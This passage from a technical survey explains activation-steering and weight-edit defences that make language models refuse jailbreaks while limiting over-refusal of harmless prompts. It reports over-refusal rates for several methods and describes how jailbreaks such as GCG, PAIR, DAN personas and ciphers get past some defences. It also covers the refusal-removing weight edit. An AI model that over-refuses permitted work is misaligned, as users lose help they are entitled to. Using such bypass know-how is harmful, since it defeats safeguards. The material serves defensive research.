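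CAST can also steer too rarely or too often, and competing research groups have found both problems. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) applied it to toxic text instead of refusal. With a strict trigger, CAST rarely steered, so increasing the steering strength had little effect, especially in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. In *ALTSTEER*, Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026) ran CAST's grid search on Llama-3.1-8B, and the resulting threshold classified many mathematics questions as harmful. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, fell from 74.6% to 0.4%, and in Qwen2.5-7B it fell from 82.9% to 1.1%. CAST's usual harmless examples are general instructions, so the search may never have had to classify prompts like these.

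### SCANS, AdaSteer and activation capping

CAST can't correct existing over-refusals, because it never subtracts the refusal direction. SCANS, a 2024 method aimed at over-refusal, adds the refusal direction when it classifies a prompt as harmful and subtracts it when it classifies the prompt as harmless.

For the four toy prompts from the earlier uniform steering example, adding 1.2 to the projections of the two harmful prompts and subtracting 1 from those of the two harmless ones makes all four responses correct. But if the method misclassifies the harmful prompt with a projection of 3.0 as harmless, subtracting 1 lowers the prompt's projection to 2.0, below the refusal threshold of 2.5, and the model answers a request it would have refused without steering. With CAST, the model would still have refused that request.

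AdaSteer (2025) replaces the yes-or-no judgement with graded strengths and steers along two directions, one for refusal ($r$) and one for harmfulness ($d$):

$$x' = x + \lambda_r(x)\,r + \lambda_d(x)\,d$$

The two strengths depend on where the activation lies along these directions, which makes use of the separation between harm and refusal described in the last section. A persona prompt that activates the harmfulness direction but not the refusal direction can receive a large push towards refusal, while a harmless question that activates only the refusal direction can receive a small or negative one. However, the strengths may not suit prompts unlike the examples used to fit them. When Kwon and colleagues tested AdaSteer, Llama-3.1-8B kept most of its accuracy on GSM8K (71.8%), but Qwen2.5-7B fell from 82.9% to 7.4%.

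Another option is to keep a projection within a range. *The Assistant Axis* (January 2026) does this with a direction that runs from other characters a model can play towards its default assistant persona. Its method, activation capping, intervenes only when the projection falls below a limit $\tau$. For a direction $a$ of length 1, the rule is

$$x' = x + \max(0,\ \tau - x \cdot a)\,a$$

With a lower limit of 2, capping adds 1.5 to a projection of 0.5 and leaves a projection of 3 unchanged. Because it adds only the shortfall, it needs no separate detector or strength setting. This works for a property that ordinary conversations already have, such as resembling the assistant. It would not work directly on the refusal direction, because a limit high enough to cause refusal would also make the model refuse every harmless prompt below it. Capping can counter jailbreaks that draw the model into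 another character, but it has no effect on a harmful request that leaves the projection in its normal range.

### AlphaSteer: a push that vanishes on harmless prompts

Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, object that earlier methods rely on hand-made conditions. They learn a matrix $\Delta$ at each steered layer and multiply it by the activation to get the push:

$$x' = x + \alpha\,\Delta x$$

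The matrix should give $\Delta x \approx 0$ on harmless prompts and $\Delta x \approx r$ on harmful ones.

To meet the harmless condition, they collect the activations at the last token of many harmless prompts as the columns of a matrix $H_b$. The null space of $H_b$ is the set of vectors orthogonal to all of these activations. They find it from the eigenvectors of $H_b H_b^{\top}$, a matrix whose size does not grow with the number of prompts. The eigenvectors with eigenvalue zero become the columns of $\hat U$, and the projector is

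$$P = \hat U \hat U^{\top}$$

Multiplying by $P$ removes any component in the span of the harmless activations, so $P x = 0$ for each of them. If $\Delta = \tilde\Delta P$, the push on these prompts is therefore zero for any $\tilde\Delta$. But with many more prompts than dimensions, the harmless activations will usually extend at least slightly in every direction, so no eigenvalue will be exactly zero. In practice, the method must then treat small eigenvalues as zero, which makes the push on harmless prompts small but not zero.

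The matrix $\tilde\Delta$ comes from a regression on harmful prompts. Let $H_m$ hold their activations, and let every column of $R$ be the same refusal vector $r$. The regression minimises

$$\|\tilde\Delta P H_m - R\|^2 + \gamma\,\|\tilde\Delta P\|^2$$

where $\gamma$ limits the size of the matrix to reduce overfitting. The solution has a closed form, with $^+$ for the pseudoinverse:

$$\tilde\Delta^{*} = R\,H_m^{\top} P^{\top}\left(P H_m H_m^{\top} P^{\top} + \gamma P P^{\top}\right)^{+}$$

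Because every column of $R$ is $r$, the result is simpler than it looks. It always has the form $\Delta = r w^{\top}$ for a single vector $w$, so the steering rule becomes

$$x' = x + \alpha\,(w \cdot x)\,r$$

AlphaSteer therefore pushes only along $r$, and the regression fits only a linear detector $w$ that sets the strength of the push. Unlike CAST's switch, the detector has no threshold.

A two-dimensional example shows each step. Suppose the harmless activations are $(1, 0)$ and $(3, 0)$. Then

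$$H_b H_b^{\top} = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad P = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

so $P$ erases the first coordinate and keeps the second. Let the harmful training prompts have activations $(1, 2)$ and $(0, 2)$, both of which $P$ maps to $(0, 2)$, and let $r = (0.6, 0.8)$. With $\gamma = 0$, the regression needs a matrix that sends $(0, 2)$ to $r$, which gives

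$$\Delta = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.3 \\ 0 & 0.4 \end{pmatrix} = r w^{\top}, \qquad w = (0,\ 0.5)$$

Setting $\gamma = 2$ would reduce the push on the harmful training prompts to 80% of $r$. The table uses $\gamma = 0$ and $\alpha = 1$. As before, the toy model refuses when the projection onto $r$ exceeds 2.5.

| Prompt | Activation | Projection before | Push | Projection after | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
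| Harmless, like the training prompts | (2, 0) | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 | Answered |
| Harmful, from the training set | (1, 2) | 2.2 | 1.0 | 3.2 | Refused |
| Harmful but disguised | (2.8, 0.2) | 1.84 | 0.1 | 1.94 | Answered |
| Harmless, of an unfamiliar kind | (2, 1.5) | 2.4 | 0.75 | 3.15 | Refused |

The disguised prompt lies so close to the harmless ones that it receives a tenth of the intended push. Raising $\alpha$ to 7 would make the model refuse it, but would also move a harmless prompt at $(3, 0.2)$ from 1.96 to 2.66, and the model would refuse that too. The projector protects only the directions that the harmless examples cover, so an unusual harmless prompt can receive most of a push meant for harmful ones, as in the last row.

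Sheng and colleagues report that, in their own tests, AlphaSteer defended against a range of jailbreaks better than earlier steering methods and largely preserved the models' general abilities. The example suggests that its performance on unfamiliar prompts depends on the training sets.

### Learned non-linear steering

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Beyond the Support*, tested how far AlphaSteer depends on the attacks it was trained on. They used six families of jailbreak on Mistral-7B and scored the replies from 0 to 100 with StrongREJECT, which gives specific, harmful replies high scores. When the training set contained only GCG, an attack that appends optimised strings of characters, AlphaSteer scored 8.8 on GCG and averaged 32.3 on the other five families. The undefended model averages 59.0 on those five, so AlphaSteer gave a good deal of protection against them, but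 much less than against GCG. Adding AutoDAN to the training set cut the AutoDAN score from 35.8 to 1.9. The score for another attack, PAIR, stayed above 35 until they added PAIR to the training set too, and then fell to 7.8.

Their alternative trains without any jailbreak prompts. A small neural network assigns a number $f(x)$ to every activation, and training makes this number higher for activations that lead to refusal than for all others. To steer, the method moves the activation uphill in 20 small steps:

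$$x^{(k+1)} = x^{(k)} + \eta\,\nabla f\big(x^{(k)}\big)$$

The gradient $\nabla f$ can point in different directions for different activations, whereas AlphaSteer always pushes along $r$. Training also penalises any slope in $f$ around harmless activations, so steering barely moves them, and rewards a steep slope around jailbroken ones.

Chen and colleagues simulate jailbroken activations by taking the activation of a harmful request that the model refuses and adding one of 512 directions, chosen because they cause large and consistent changes in later layers. For a typical harmful request, 148 of these directions led Llama-3-8B to comply, and 267 led Mistral-7B to. Training alternates between looking for directions that produce activations the network corrects poorly and updating the network to correct those activations.

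The table gives the average StrongREJECT score over all six attacks, followed by the share of harmless questions refused on OR-Bench, a set of prompts that sound riskier than they are. Lower is better for both.

| Model | Undefended | AlphaSteer | Non-linear steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 14.9 / 7.4% | 5.4 / 24.4% | 4.0 / 16.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 59.7 / 1.7% | 5.9 / 25.6% | 5.3 / 20.7% |
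| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.3 / 4.6% | 4.5 / 25.5% | 4.5 / 23.3% |

The new network's gains over AlphaSteer on jailbreaks are small, but they are impressive because it trained on none of the six attacks, while the Mistral version of AlphaSteer trained on all of them. Over-refusal is a more serious problem. Every model refused many more harmless questions than before, and Mistral's rate rose about twelvefold. The rates may be even higher on other prompts, because 500 of the network's training prompts also came from OR-Bench.

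Non-linearity contributed little. In an ablation on Mistral, a single linear step averaged 5.9 on five of the attacks, repeated linear steps averaged 5.2, and the full network averaged 4.9. Over-refusal was 23.8%, 22.5% and 20.7%, respectively. The method did not remove the trade-off between the two failures. As Chen and colleagues increased the number of steps, harmful scores fell and over-refusal rose in all three models. They also warn that attacks written in ciphers may produce activations that their simulation cannot reach.

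### ALTSTEER: steering what follows the refusal

Every method so far aims at refusal, but a bare "I can't answer that" doesn't help the user. Kwon and colleagues designed ALTSTEER to make a model refuse, explain why, and then suggest something safe. At each layer, ALTSTEER computes the cosine similarity between the prompt's last activation and that layer's refusal direction, and it steers if the average over all layers is positive.

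They build the refusal direction $v_{\text{ref}}$ from harmful prompts that the model refused and harmful prompts that it answered, which removes much of the contrast between harmful and harmless topics. A second vector, $v_{\text{alt}}$, comes from two styles of refusal to the same harmful prompts. One gives a reason and a safe alternative, and the other gives neither. They subtract the average activation for bare refusals from the average for explained ones, and remove the component along $v_{\text{ref}}$. At token $i$ of a reply of at most $T = 512$ tokens, the strengths are

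$$\lambda_{\text{ref}}(i) = \lambda_{\text{ref}}^{(0)}\left(1 - \sqrt{i/T}\right), \qquad \lambda_{\text{alt}}(i) = \lambda_{\text{alt}}^{(0)}\left(1 + \sqrt{i/T}\right)$$

For Llama-3.1-8B, the refusal strength starts at 1.5 and the alternative strength at 1.0. By token 128, the refusal strength has fallen to 0.75 and the alternative strength has risen to 1.5, so the model begins with a refusal and then turns towards suggestions.

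Across four sets of harmful prompts, steering raised the share of Llama's replies that offered a safe alternative from 22.4% to 61.1%. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share fell from 84.3% to 83.1%. Maths accuracy and compliance on XSTest changed little in either model.

Some of the extra suggestions were unsafe. Among Llama's replies with an alternative, the share containing unsafe content rose from 8.6% to 18.0%. Because far more replies now contained an alternative, unsafe ones rose more steeply as a share of all replies to harmful prompts, from about 2% to about 13%. Steering with the alternative vector alone produced unsafe content in 24.9% of the alternatives, so adding the refusal vector does reduce unsafe content somewhat. Refusal rates barely changed, so ALTSTEER improves the form of refusals but is not a stronger defence.

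Its trigger also limits what it could do against jailbreaks. Steering turns on when the score is positive, which means the model is already leaning towards refusal. A persona prompt that registers as harmful without activating the refusal direction would tend to leave the steering off, although this is when steering is most needed. On Llama, the trigger fired on about 77% of harmful prompts, and 96% of the prompts that set it off were harmful. Kwon and colleagues preferred this cautious setting because most prompts in ordinary use are harmless. Their results are weak evidence about jailbreaks because the unsteered Llama already refused more than 90% of prompts in three of the four harmful test sets.

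### TERM: a defence without a refusal direction

Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERM*, drop the refusal direction altogether and watch how the model's attention spreads as it writes. At each token, attention gives every earlier token a weight $p_i$, and the weights add up to 1. Normalised entropy measures how evenly they are spread over $n$ tokens:

$$H = -\frac{1}{\log n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \log p_i$$

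Weights of 0.5 and 0.5 on two tokens give an entropy of 1, while 0.9 and 0.1 give about 0.47. TERM measures the average entropy at one layer while the model reads the end of the prompt, and then compares recent tokens of the reply with this baseline. When attention becomes more diffuse than the baseline by more than a set margin, a running signal $C_t$ between 0 and 1 increases. The method then rescales what that layer adds to the residual stream:

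$$x_{\text{out}} = x_{\text{in}} + \omega_t\,(\text{layer's update}), \qquad \omega_t = \max(-1,\ 1 - \beta C_t)$$

A low signal leaves the update nearly unchanged. When $\omega_t$ is 0, the layer has no effect, and a negative $\omega_t$ reverses the update. The check continues throughout the reply, so it can respond to something that appears only as the model writes, unlike CAST's check of the prompt.

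TERM's resistance to jailbreaks comes mostly from reversing the update. When Dang and colleagues allowed TERM to shrink the update but not reverse it, Llama-3.1-8B resisted 41.7% of jailbreaks, barely more than the 38.1% with no defence. The baseline and the running signal matter for harmless prompts, since removing either raised over-refusal from 1.4% to about 80%. In a later analysis, activations for jailbreaks moved towards the refusal direction and activations for XSTest prompts moved away from it, but the analysis does not explain why reversing a layer's update should have this effect. The evidence for entropy as a warning signal is also limited, because it comes from comparing harmful requests with GSM8K maths problems, which are easy to tell apart.

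On three models, Dang and colleagues compared TERM with CAST, AdaSteer and three other steering defences. Surgical removes the components linked to needless refusals from the refusal vector, while Jailbreak Antidote and InferAligner add safety vectors to activations in other ways. Each table cell gives the average share of attacks blocked across seven kinds of jailbreak, then the average share of harmless prompts refused on XSTest and a similar set, OKTest.

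| Defence | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.1% / 5.6% | 41.4% / 5.0% | 30.3% / 13.7% |
| CAST | 63.4% / 5.0% | 42.0% / 4.4% | 34.1% / 18.1% |
| InferAligner | 71.9% / 19.5% | 65.9% / 6.6% | 70.7% / 25.6% |
| Surgical | 75.7% / 17.6% | 40.0% / 4.8% | 79.0% / 9.4% |
| Jailbreak Antidote | 76.6% / 8.6% | 69.6% / 6.8% | 41.6% / 16.7% |
| AdaSteer | 91.9% / 2.1% | 91.7% / 8.9% | 85.9% / 7.2% |
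| TERM | 97.0% / 1.4% | 98.4% / 0.6% | 89.3% / 6.8% |

TERM has the best averages on all three models, followed by AdaSteer. Part of the difference comes from requests encoded in a cipher. TERM blocked at least 97% of these on each model, AdaSteer blocked 75% to 88%, and CAST blocked none. The comparison does not include AlphaSteer. With TERM, Llama ran at 94% of its undefended speed, and TERM's replies to ordinary instructions beat the undefended models' replies in about half of comparisons.

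The gains are smaller on models that already resist these attacks. TERM raised the share of attacks blocked from 94.6% to 95.6% on Qwen3.5-9B and from 95.0% to 95.6% on Llama-3.2-3B. On Qwen3-14B, the share rose from 72.7% to 79.1%, but refusals of harmless prompts also rose, from 2.9% to 7.4%.

### Comparing the methods

For SCANS and activation capping, the weakness in this table follows from the design and is not a test result.

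| Method | What sets the push | What needs fitting or training | What changes at run time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed push | Nothing; it is the same for every prompt | One direction | Adds $\alpha r$ | Refuses harmless prompts too (Lee and colleagues) |
| CAST | Similarity to a condition vector | Two vectors, a layer and a threshold | Adds a vector for the whole reply, or nothing | Can switch on for maths questions (Kwon and colleagues) |
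| SCANS | A judgement of whether the prompt is harmful | A direction and the harm judgement | Adds or subtracts the direction | A wrong judgement can undo a correct refusal |
| AdaSteer | Position along the refusal and harmfulness directions | Two directions and two strength rules | Adds varying amounts of both | Maths accuracy collapsed in Qwen2.5 (Kwon and colleagues) |
| Activation capping | Shortfall below a limit | One direction and the limit | Restores the projection to the limit | No effect on attacks that stay within range |
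| AlphaSteer | The part of the activation outside the harmless subspace | A matrix for each steered layer | Adds $\alpha\Delta x$ | Weaker on unfamiliar attacks (Chen and colleagues) |
| Non-linear steering | Slope of a learned function | A small network, using simulated jailbreaks | Takes 20 steps uphill | Over-refusal of 17% to 23% (Chen and colleagues) |
| ALTSTEER | Average alignment with the refusal direction | Two vectors and their strengths | Adds fading refusal and growing alternatives | More unsafe suggestions (Kwon and colleagues) |
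| TERM | Attention more diffuse than on the prompt | A layer and several settings, but no direction | Rescales or reverses one layer's update | Little gain on models that are already robust (Dang and colleagues) |

All the test results in this section come from researchers presenting their own methods, and the choice of tests affects the ranking. AdaSteer is the strongest competing method in the comparison by Dang and colleagues, which has no maths test, but it looks unusable on Qwen2.5-7B in the comparison by Kwon and colleagues, which includes one. Results can also differ on the same test. On XSTest, both groups found that the undefended Llama-3.1-8B refused 6% to 7% of harmless prompts. With CAST, the rate rose to 12.4% for Kwon and colleagues but fell to 6.0% for Dang and colleagues. Researchers who run CAST have to choose its threshold, layers and strength, so its score partly reflects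 how well they tuned it.

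## How can a weight edit make answering depend on judged harm?

Steering needs extra code to change the activations every time the model runs, whereas a weight edit changes the model once, and the edited model runs on ordinary software. The simplest such edit weakens the model's refusals. Let $W$ be a matrix whose output goes into the residual stream, and let $r$ be a refusal direction of length 1. Replacing $W$ with $(I - r r^{\top})W$ removes the component along $r$ from the matrix's output, and the edit is repeated for such matrices throughout the model.

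### ROSI: a permanent push towards refusal

Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Turning the Spell Around*, reverse this edit to strengthen refusal. Their method, rank-one safety injection (ROSI), takes a difference-of-means direction $r$ from 50 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, and edits every matrix that writes to the residual stream:

$$W' = W + \alpha\, r\, \bar w^{\top}$$

Here $\bar w$ is the average of the rows of $W$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. The added matrix has rank one because every column is a multiple of $r$, so the edit changes the output only along $r$.

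The size of the change depends on the input. If $h$ is the input to the matrix, the new output is

$$W'h = Wh + \alpha\,(\bar w \cdot h)\, r$$

Each entry of $Wh$ is the product of one row of $W$ with $h$, so $\bar w \cdot h$ is the average entry of the original output. If the original output is $(3, 1)$, the average is 2, and with $\alpha = 0.5$ the edit adds $r$. If the output is $(-3, 1)$, the average is $-1$, and the same edit adds $-0.5r$, which pushes away from refusal. Abu Shairah and colleagues intend the push to be small and consistent, and they justify the formula by its effect on an average input.

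ROSI therefore still changes only the strength of refusal. In the steering rule $x' = x + \alpha\, g(x)\, r$, it corresponds to setting $g(x)$ to the average entry of a matrix's output, which is not designed to be larger for harmful prompts. AlphaSteer also pushes only along $r$, but it uses harmful and harmless examples to learn the vector that sets the size of the push, whereas ROSI takes that vector from the existing weights.

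The method is effective at making models refuse more. Abu Shairah and colleagues tested nine safety-trained models on 550 harmful questions, 512 ordinary instructions and several sets of jailbreaks, including WildJailbreak. The table shows results for five of the nine models before and after the edit.

| Model | Harmful questions refused | Ordinary instructions answered | WildJailbreak attacks that succeeded |
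|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 90.4% → 99.3% | 98.6% → 91.4% | 91.8% → 58.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 79.5% → 92.7% | 99.2% → 95.9% | 18.7% → 7.5% |
| Yi-6B | 81.3% → 99.5% | 99.6% → 97.7% | 89.4% → 44.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.8% → 100% | 100% → 99.0% | 90.7% → 36.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.2% → 99.1% | 99.6% → 99.6% | 14.8% → 1.8% |

Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, changed by at most 0.6 points in any of the nine models. After the edit, seven models answered fewer instructions from Alpaca, a set of everyday requests that models almost never refuse, but the drop was below two points in five of them. The drop could be much larger on harmless prompts that sound dangerous, because a general push towards refusal affects those first.

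Abu Shairah and colleagues also edited four Dolphin models, which their developers had fine-tuned to ignore safety. These models refuse too rarely to give a useful direction, so the researchers added a system prompt telling them to reject harmful requests, extracted $r$, and then removed the prompt for testing. The edit raised the share of harmful questions that the 8-billion-parameter Llama version refused from 65.8% to 100%. However, 82.3% of DAN jailbreaks, which ask the model to play a character without rules, still worked on it, down from 90.3%. When the researchers extracted $r$ without the system prompt, three of the four models refused less often than before the edit.

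### Choosing which components to edit

LLM-VA, which Zhang and colleagues presented at the ACL conference in July 2026, also makes rank-one edits that write along a single direction, but how much they write depends on the model's own harm signal.

Zhang and colleagues first train the two support vector machines described earlier on the output of every attention and MLP component, each of which they call a "layer". Projections onto the benign vector $v_b$ are positive for harmless prompts, and those onto the answer vector $v_a$ are positive for prompts that the model answers. They use the outputs of single components rather than the residual stream because editing one component can't directly control the stream's running total.

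To decide which components to edit, they extract the same two vectors from the final residual stream, which determines the reply, and compare each component's vectors with them. The score for component $l$ is

$$\text{Score}^{(l)} = \left(v_a^{\text{fin}} \cdot v_a^{(l)}\right)\text{Acc}_a^{(l)} + \left(v_b^{\text{fin}} \cdot v_b^{(l)}\right)\text{Acc}_b^{(l)}$$

where $\text{Acc}_a$ and $\text{Acc}_b$ are the accuracies of the two classifiers on validation prompts. A component with cosines of 0.5 and 0.4 and accuracies of 90% and 95% scores $0.45 + 0.38 = 0.83$.

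Zhang and colleagues multiply cosine by accuracy so that a component scores highly only if both are high. Accuracy is a weak filter, though, because guessing still gets half of a balanced set right. A component with a cosine of 0.6 and an accuracy of 50% adds 0.3 to the sum, the same as one with a cosine of 0.3 and perfect accuracy. A component can also be selected on the strength of only one of the sum's two terms.

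Components in later layers tend to score higher. The researchers edit the 30 to 60 highest-scoring components, depending on the model. In Llama-3.1-8B, they edit 42 of the 64 components (two per layer across 32 layers), so the method changes most of the network.

### Deriving the edit

Each component ends with a matrix $W$ that turns its internal values into the update it adds to the residual stream. Zhang and colleagues write the internal values as a row vector $x$, so the update is $o = xW$. They look for a change $\Delta$ to the matrix that satisfies

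$$x(W + \Delta)\,v_a = \frac{\sigma_a}{\sigma_b}\; x W v_b \quad \text{for every } x$$

The edit makes the projection of the edited output onto the answer vector equal to a constant times the projection of the original output onto the benign vector. This pushes the model towards answering prompts that register as harmless and towards refusing prompts that register as harmful.

The constant keeps the new projections on the same scale as the old ones. $\sigma_a$ and $\sigma_b$ are the standard deviations of the answer and benign projections over the training prompts. If $\sigma_a = 3$ and $\sigma_b = 2$, multiplying the benign projections by 1.5 gives them a standard deviation of 3, the spread that later layers normally receive along $v_a$.

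Because the equation has to hold for every $x$, we can drop $x$ and rearrange:

$$\Delta v_a = \frac{\sigma_a}{\sigma_b} W v_b - W v_a$$

Many matrices satisfy this, since it fixes only what $\Delta$ does to the single vector $v_a$. Call the right-hand side $u$. One solution is $\Delta = u v_a^{\top}$, because $v_a$ has length 1 and so $u v_a^{\top} v_a = u$. Every other solution has the form $u v_a^{\top} + N$, where $N$ is a matrix with $N v_a = 0$. The squared entries of such a matrix add up to $\|u\|^2 + \|N\|^2$, so the smallest change to the weights has $N = 0$. This gives the update used in LLM-VA, where $k$ stands for the ratio $\sigma_a/\sigma_b$:

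$$\Delta = u\,v_a^{\top} = W\,(k\,v_b - v_a)\,v_a^{\top}$$

Its effect is easier to see in the component's output $o$, which becomes

$$o' = o - (o \cdot v_a)\,v_a + k\,(o \cdot v_b)\,v_a$$

The second term erases the old answer signal, just as the edit at the start of this section erases the refusal direction. The third term writes a new answer signal in proportion to the benign projection. LLM-VA thus builds conditional steering into the weights, with the component's own harm signal as the detector. The three edits compare as follows:

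| Edit | What it adds to the output $o$ | What sets the amount |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the refusal direction | $-(o \cdot r)\,r$ | The existing refusal signal |
| ROSI | $\alpha\,(\text{average entry of } o)\,r$ | The average entry, which has no designed link to harm |
| LLM-VA | $(k\, o \cdot v_b - o \cdot v_a)\,v_a$ | The existing answer signal and the harm signal |

Because $v_a$ and $v_b$ are perpendicular, an edit that writes along $v_a$ leaves the component's harm signal intact for later layers. Such an edit changes the benign projection by $v_a \cdot v_b$ times the amount written, which is zero here. The right angle does not show that judging harm and deciding to answer are independent processes.

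### A worked example

Let $v_a = (1, 0)$ and $v_b = (0, 1)$, so that the two coordinates of an output are its answer and benign projections, and let $\sigma_a/\sigma_b = 1.5$. Suppose the model answers when the answer projection is positive. The model correctly judges a prompt at $(2, -1)$ to be harmful but still answers it. The edit adds $1.5 \times (-1) - 2 = -3.5$ to the first coordinate, which moves the prompt to $(-1.5, -1)$, so the model refuses. For a harmless prompt at $(-1, 2)$, the edit adds $1.5 \times 2 + 1 = 4$, which moves it to $(3, 2)$, so the model now answers.

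| Prompt | Before | Response | After | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, registers as harmful | (2, −1) | Answered | (−1.5, −1) | Refused |
| Harmless, registers as harmless | (−1, 2) | Refused | (3, 2) | Answered |
| Harmful, registers as harmless | (−2, 0.5) | Refused | (0.75, 0.5) | Answered |
| Harmless, registers as harmful | (2, −0.4) | Answered | (−0.6, −0.4) | Refused |

No uniform push could correct both of the first two prompts, because the harmful one starts with the higher answer projection.

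The edit turned correct responses to the last two prompts into incorrect ones. After the edit, the answer projection is always 1.5 times the benign projection, so the two always have the same sign. The edited component is therefore wrong whenever the benign projection has the wrong sign, and any information about harm in the old answer projection is lost. The third prompt had a strong refusal signal of $-2$ and only a weak, mistaken benign signal of 0.5, but the outcome now depends only on the benign signal.

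The edit can still be worth making. Suppose that the benign vector classifies 90% of prompts correctly, that the old answer vector leads to the right response on 70%, and that their errors are independent. The edit corrects $0.9 \times 0.3 = 27\%$ of responses and spoils $0.1 \times 0.7 = 7\%$, so accuracy rises from 70% to 90%. If the benign vector were right on only 60% of prompts, the edit would correct 18% of responses and spoil 28%, so accuracy would fall to 60%. Jailbreaks that disguise a harmful request can make the benign vector misclassify it, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that someone who can manipulate the harm signal might get past the alignment.

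Matching the signs also relies on both boundaries passing through the origin, as the researchers found in their models. If the true boundary for the benign vector were at 0.5, a harmful prompt with a projection of 0.3 would fall on the harmful side, but the edit would still push the model towards answering.

Zhang and colleagues describe the edited model's willingness to answer as causally dependent on its safety assessment. The edit guarantees this dependence only for the projection at an edited component. Whether the whole reply depends on the assessment has to be tested experimentally, because the residual stream also contains contributions from unedited components, and a vector that separates answered prompts from refused ones may not be the one that produces the refusal.

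### Repeating the edit

Editing one component changes the inputs to all the components after it, so vectors extracted beforehand no longer fit exactly. Zhang and colleagues therefore repeat the whole procedure:

1. They extract both vectors again at every component of the current model.
2. They recompute the scores and select the highest-scoring components.
3. They apply the update to the selected components.
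4. They measure performance on a set of validation prompts.

They allow at most 30 rounds, stop early if the validation score has not improved for three rounds, and keep the model from the best round. Most models took 20 to 30 rounds to settle.

A single update has a closed form and needs no gradient descent, but the full method searches over many edited models and uses the validation score to choose which one to keep. The researchers write that LLM-VA needs no further tuning for a new model, but they list as a limitation that the best number of rounds and of edited components varies from model to model.

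LLM-VA also has no equivalent of ROSI's $\alpha$, so a developer can't change a setting to make a medical assistant refuse more often than the default. Zhang and colleagues leave such adjustments to future work.

### Models, prompts and baselines

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on twelve chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral, Phi and Qwen families. The harmful prompts came from two parts of the S-Eval benchmark, one containing risky requests and the other attacks. The harmless prompts came from the over-refusal collection ORFuzzSet and from Natural Questions, a set of ordinary factual questions.

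The researchers took 500 prompts from each of the four datasets and report choosing ones on which the original models had failed. They can't have chosen only failures by the model under test, because every unedited model would then have had an attack success rate and an over-refusal rate of 100%, and the unedited Llama-3.1-8B had rates of 7% and 53%. They may have pooled failures from several models. The prompts are harder than everyday ones, so the error rates do not estimate how often a model fails in ordinary use.

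Each of the four datasets supplied 400 prompts for training, 50 for validation and 50 for testing. The test therefore measures how well the alignment works on the kinds of prompt used in training.

Zhang and colleagues included SCANS and AlphaSteer in their comparison. They also included VectorSteer, which applies a fixed push along the answer vector, and AlphaSteer+, their own variant of AlphaSteer that protects the prompts the model already handles correctly. They did not test CAST or any fine-tuned model, although their overview of alternatives mentions both.

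LLM-VA had an advantage in tuning. The researchers ran the other methods with the settings from the original publications or, for models without published settings, with those of a similar model. For LLM-VA, they set the number of edited components separately for each model and used validation prompts to choose the round. The varying results for CAST showed that settings can change a method's score a good deal.

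A single judge model, Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, classified each response as an answer or a refusal. Zhang and colleagues tried separate judges for harmful and harmless prompts, but the two applied different standards, and in one case the measured over-refusal rate reached 100%. They explain that inconsistent judges would lead LLM-VA to align the wrong vectors, which implies that the judge's labels also shape the edit. LLM-VA is therefore tested by the same judge whose standard it learned. If that judge misclassifies some partial answers as refusals, LLM-VA could learn to produce such answers and score well for them.

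### Main results

The main measure is F1, which here counts an answered harmless prompt as a success and combines both kinds of error into a score between 0 and 1. With LLM-VA, the average F1 over the twelve models rose from 0.56 to 0.77, while the attack success rate fell by an average of 18.5 percentage points and the over-refusal rate by 22. LLM-VA's average F1 was 11.45% higher in relative terms than that of AlphaSteer, the second-best method, which puts AlphaSteer at about 0.69. A model that answered everything would score 0.67 on this evenly balanced test set, so the fall in both error rates is better evidence for LLM-VA than the F1 score alone.

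A uniform push would lower one rate and raise the other, so a fall in both averages supports the method's central idea. Mistral-7B, which began by answering most of the harmful prompts, mainly improved on those, while Llama-3.1-8B mainly improved on the harmless ones. Zhang and colleagues call this automatic adaptation to each model's bias. Part of it reflects where there was room to improve, since an attack success rate of 7% can't fall by more than 7 points. Still, the fixed push and both versions of AlphaSteer brought little improvement on models like Llama, which need to refuse less often.

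To check whether the edits damaged other abilities, the researchers used five language-classification tasks and the maths problems in GSM8K. LLM-VA retained 95.92% of the original performance on average, and more than 95% in nine of the twelve models. AlphaSteer retained 94.50% on average, VectorSteer 89.74%, and SCANS by far the least.

Accuracy fell most on maths, where 91.60% of the original was retained, while most models kept over 97% on the classification tasks. Zhang and colleagues suggest that changes in activations can break a chain of reasoning, in which every step has to be right. This could happen because the derivation's requirement covers every possible input, so the edit replaces whatever a component writes along $v_a$ at every token, including those in the middle of a calculation. If that direction also carries information unrelated to refusal, the edit destroys it. The classification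 tasks need only a short label, so they would reveal less of this damage, and none of the six tasks measures the quality of longer writing.

LLM-VA had the highest F1 on eight of the twelve models. The exceptions were Phi-3.5-4B, Phi-4-4B, Mistral-7B and Qwen3-14B.

### What the ablations show

Zhang and colleagues first tested whether the method needs the right vectors. They replaced $v_a$ and $v_b$ with random vectors at a set angle from the originals and repeated the alignment. At 30 degrees, F1 fell by 5.40% on average. At 60 degrees, every model did worse than with the correct vectors. At 90 degrees, where the replacements have no component along the originals, F1 fell by 24.82% on average. If this is a relative change, like the other F1 comparisons, average F1 fell to about 0.58, close to the unedited models' 0.56.

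This is the best evidence that the gains come from the content of the two vectors. Random edits went through the same rounds and selection but achieved almost nothing. The small loss at 30 degrees also suggests that the vectors need not be exact, so a simpler difference of means might do as well. The LLM-VA paper reports no version built that way.

The effect of more rounds varied by model. Llama-3.1-8B improved quickly and levelled off around round 19. Phi-4-4B peaked around round 19, then got worse. Qwen3-14B was still improving at round 30, so the researchers continued to round 60 and saw further gains.

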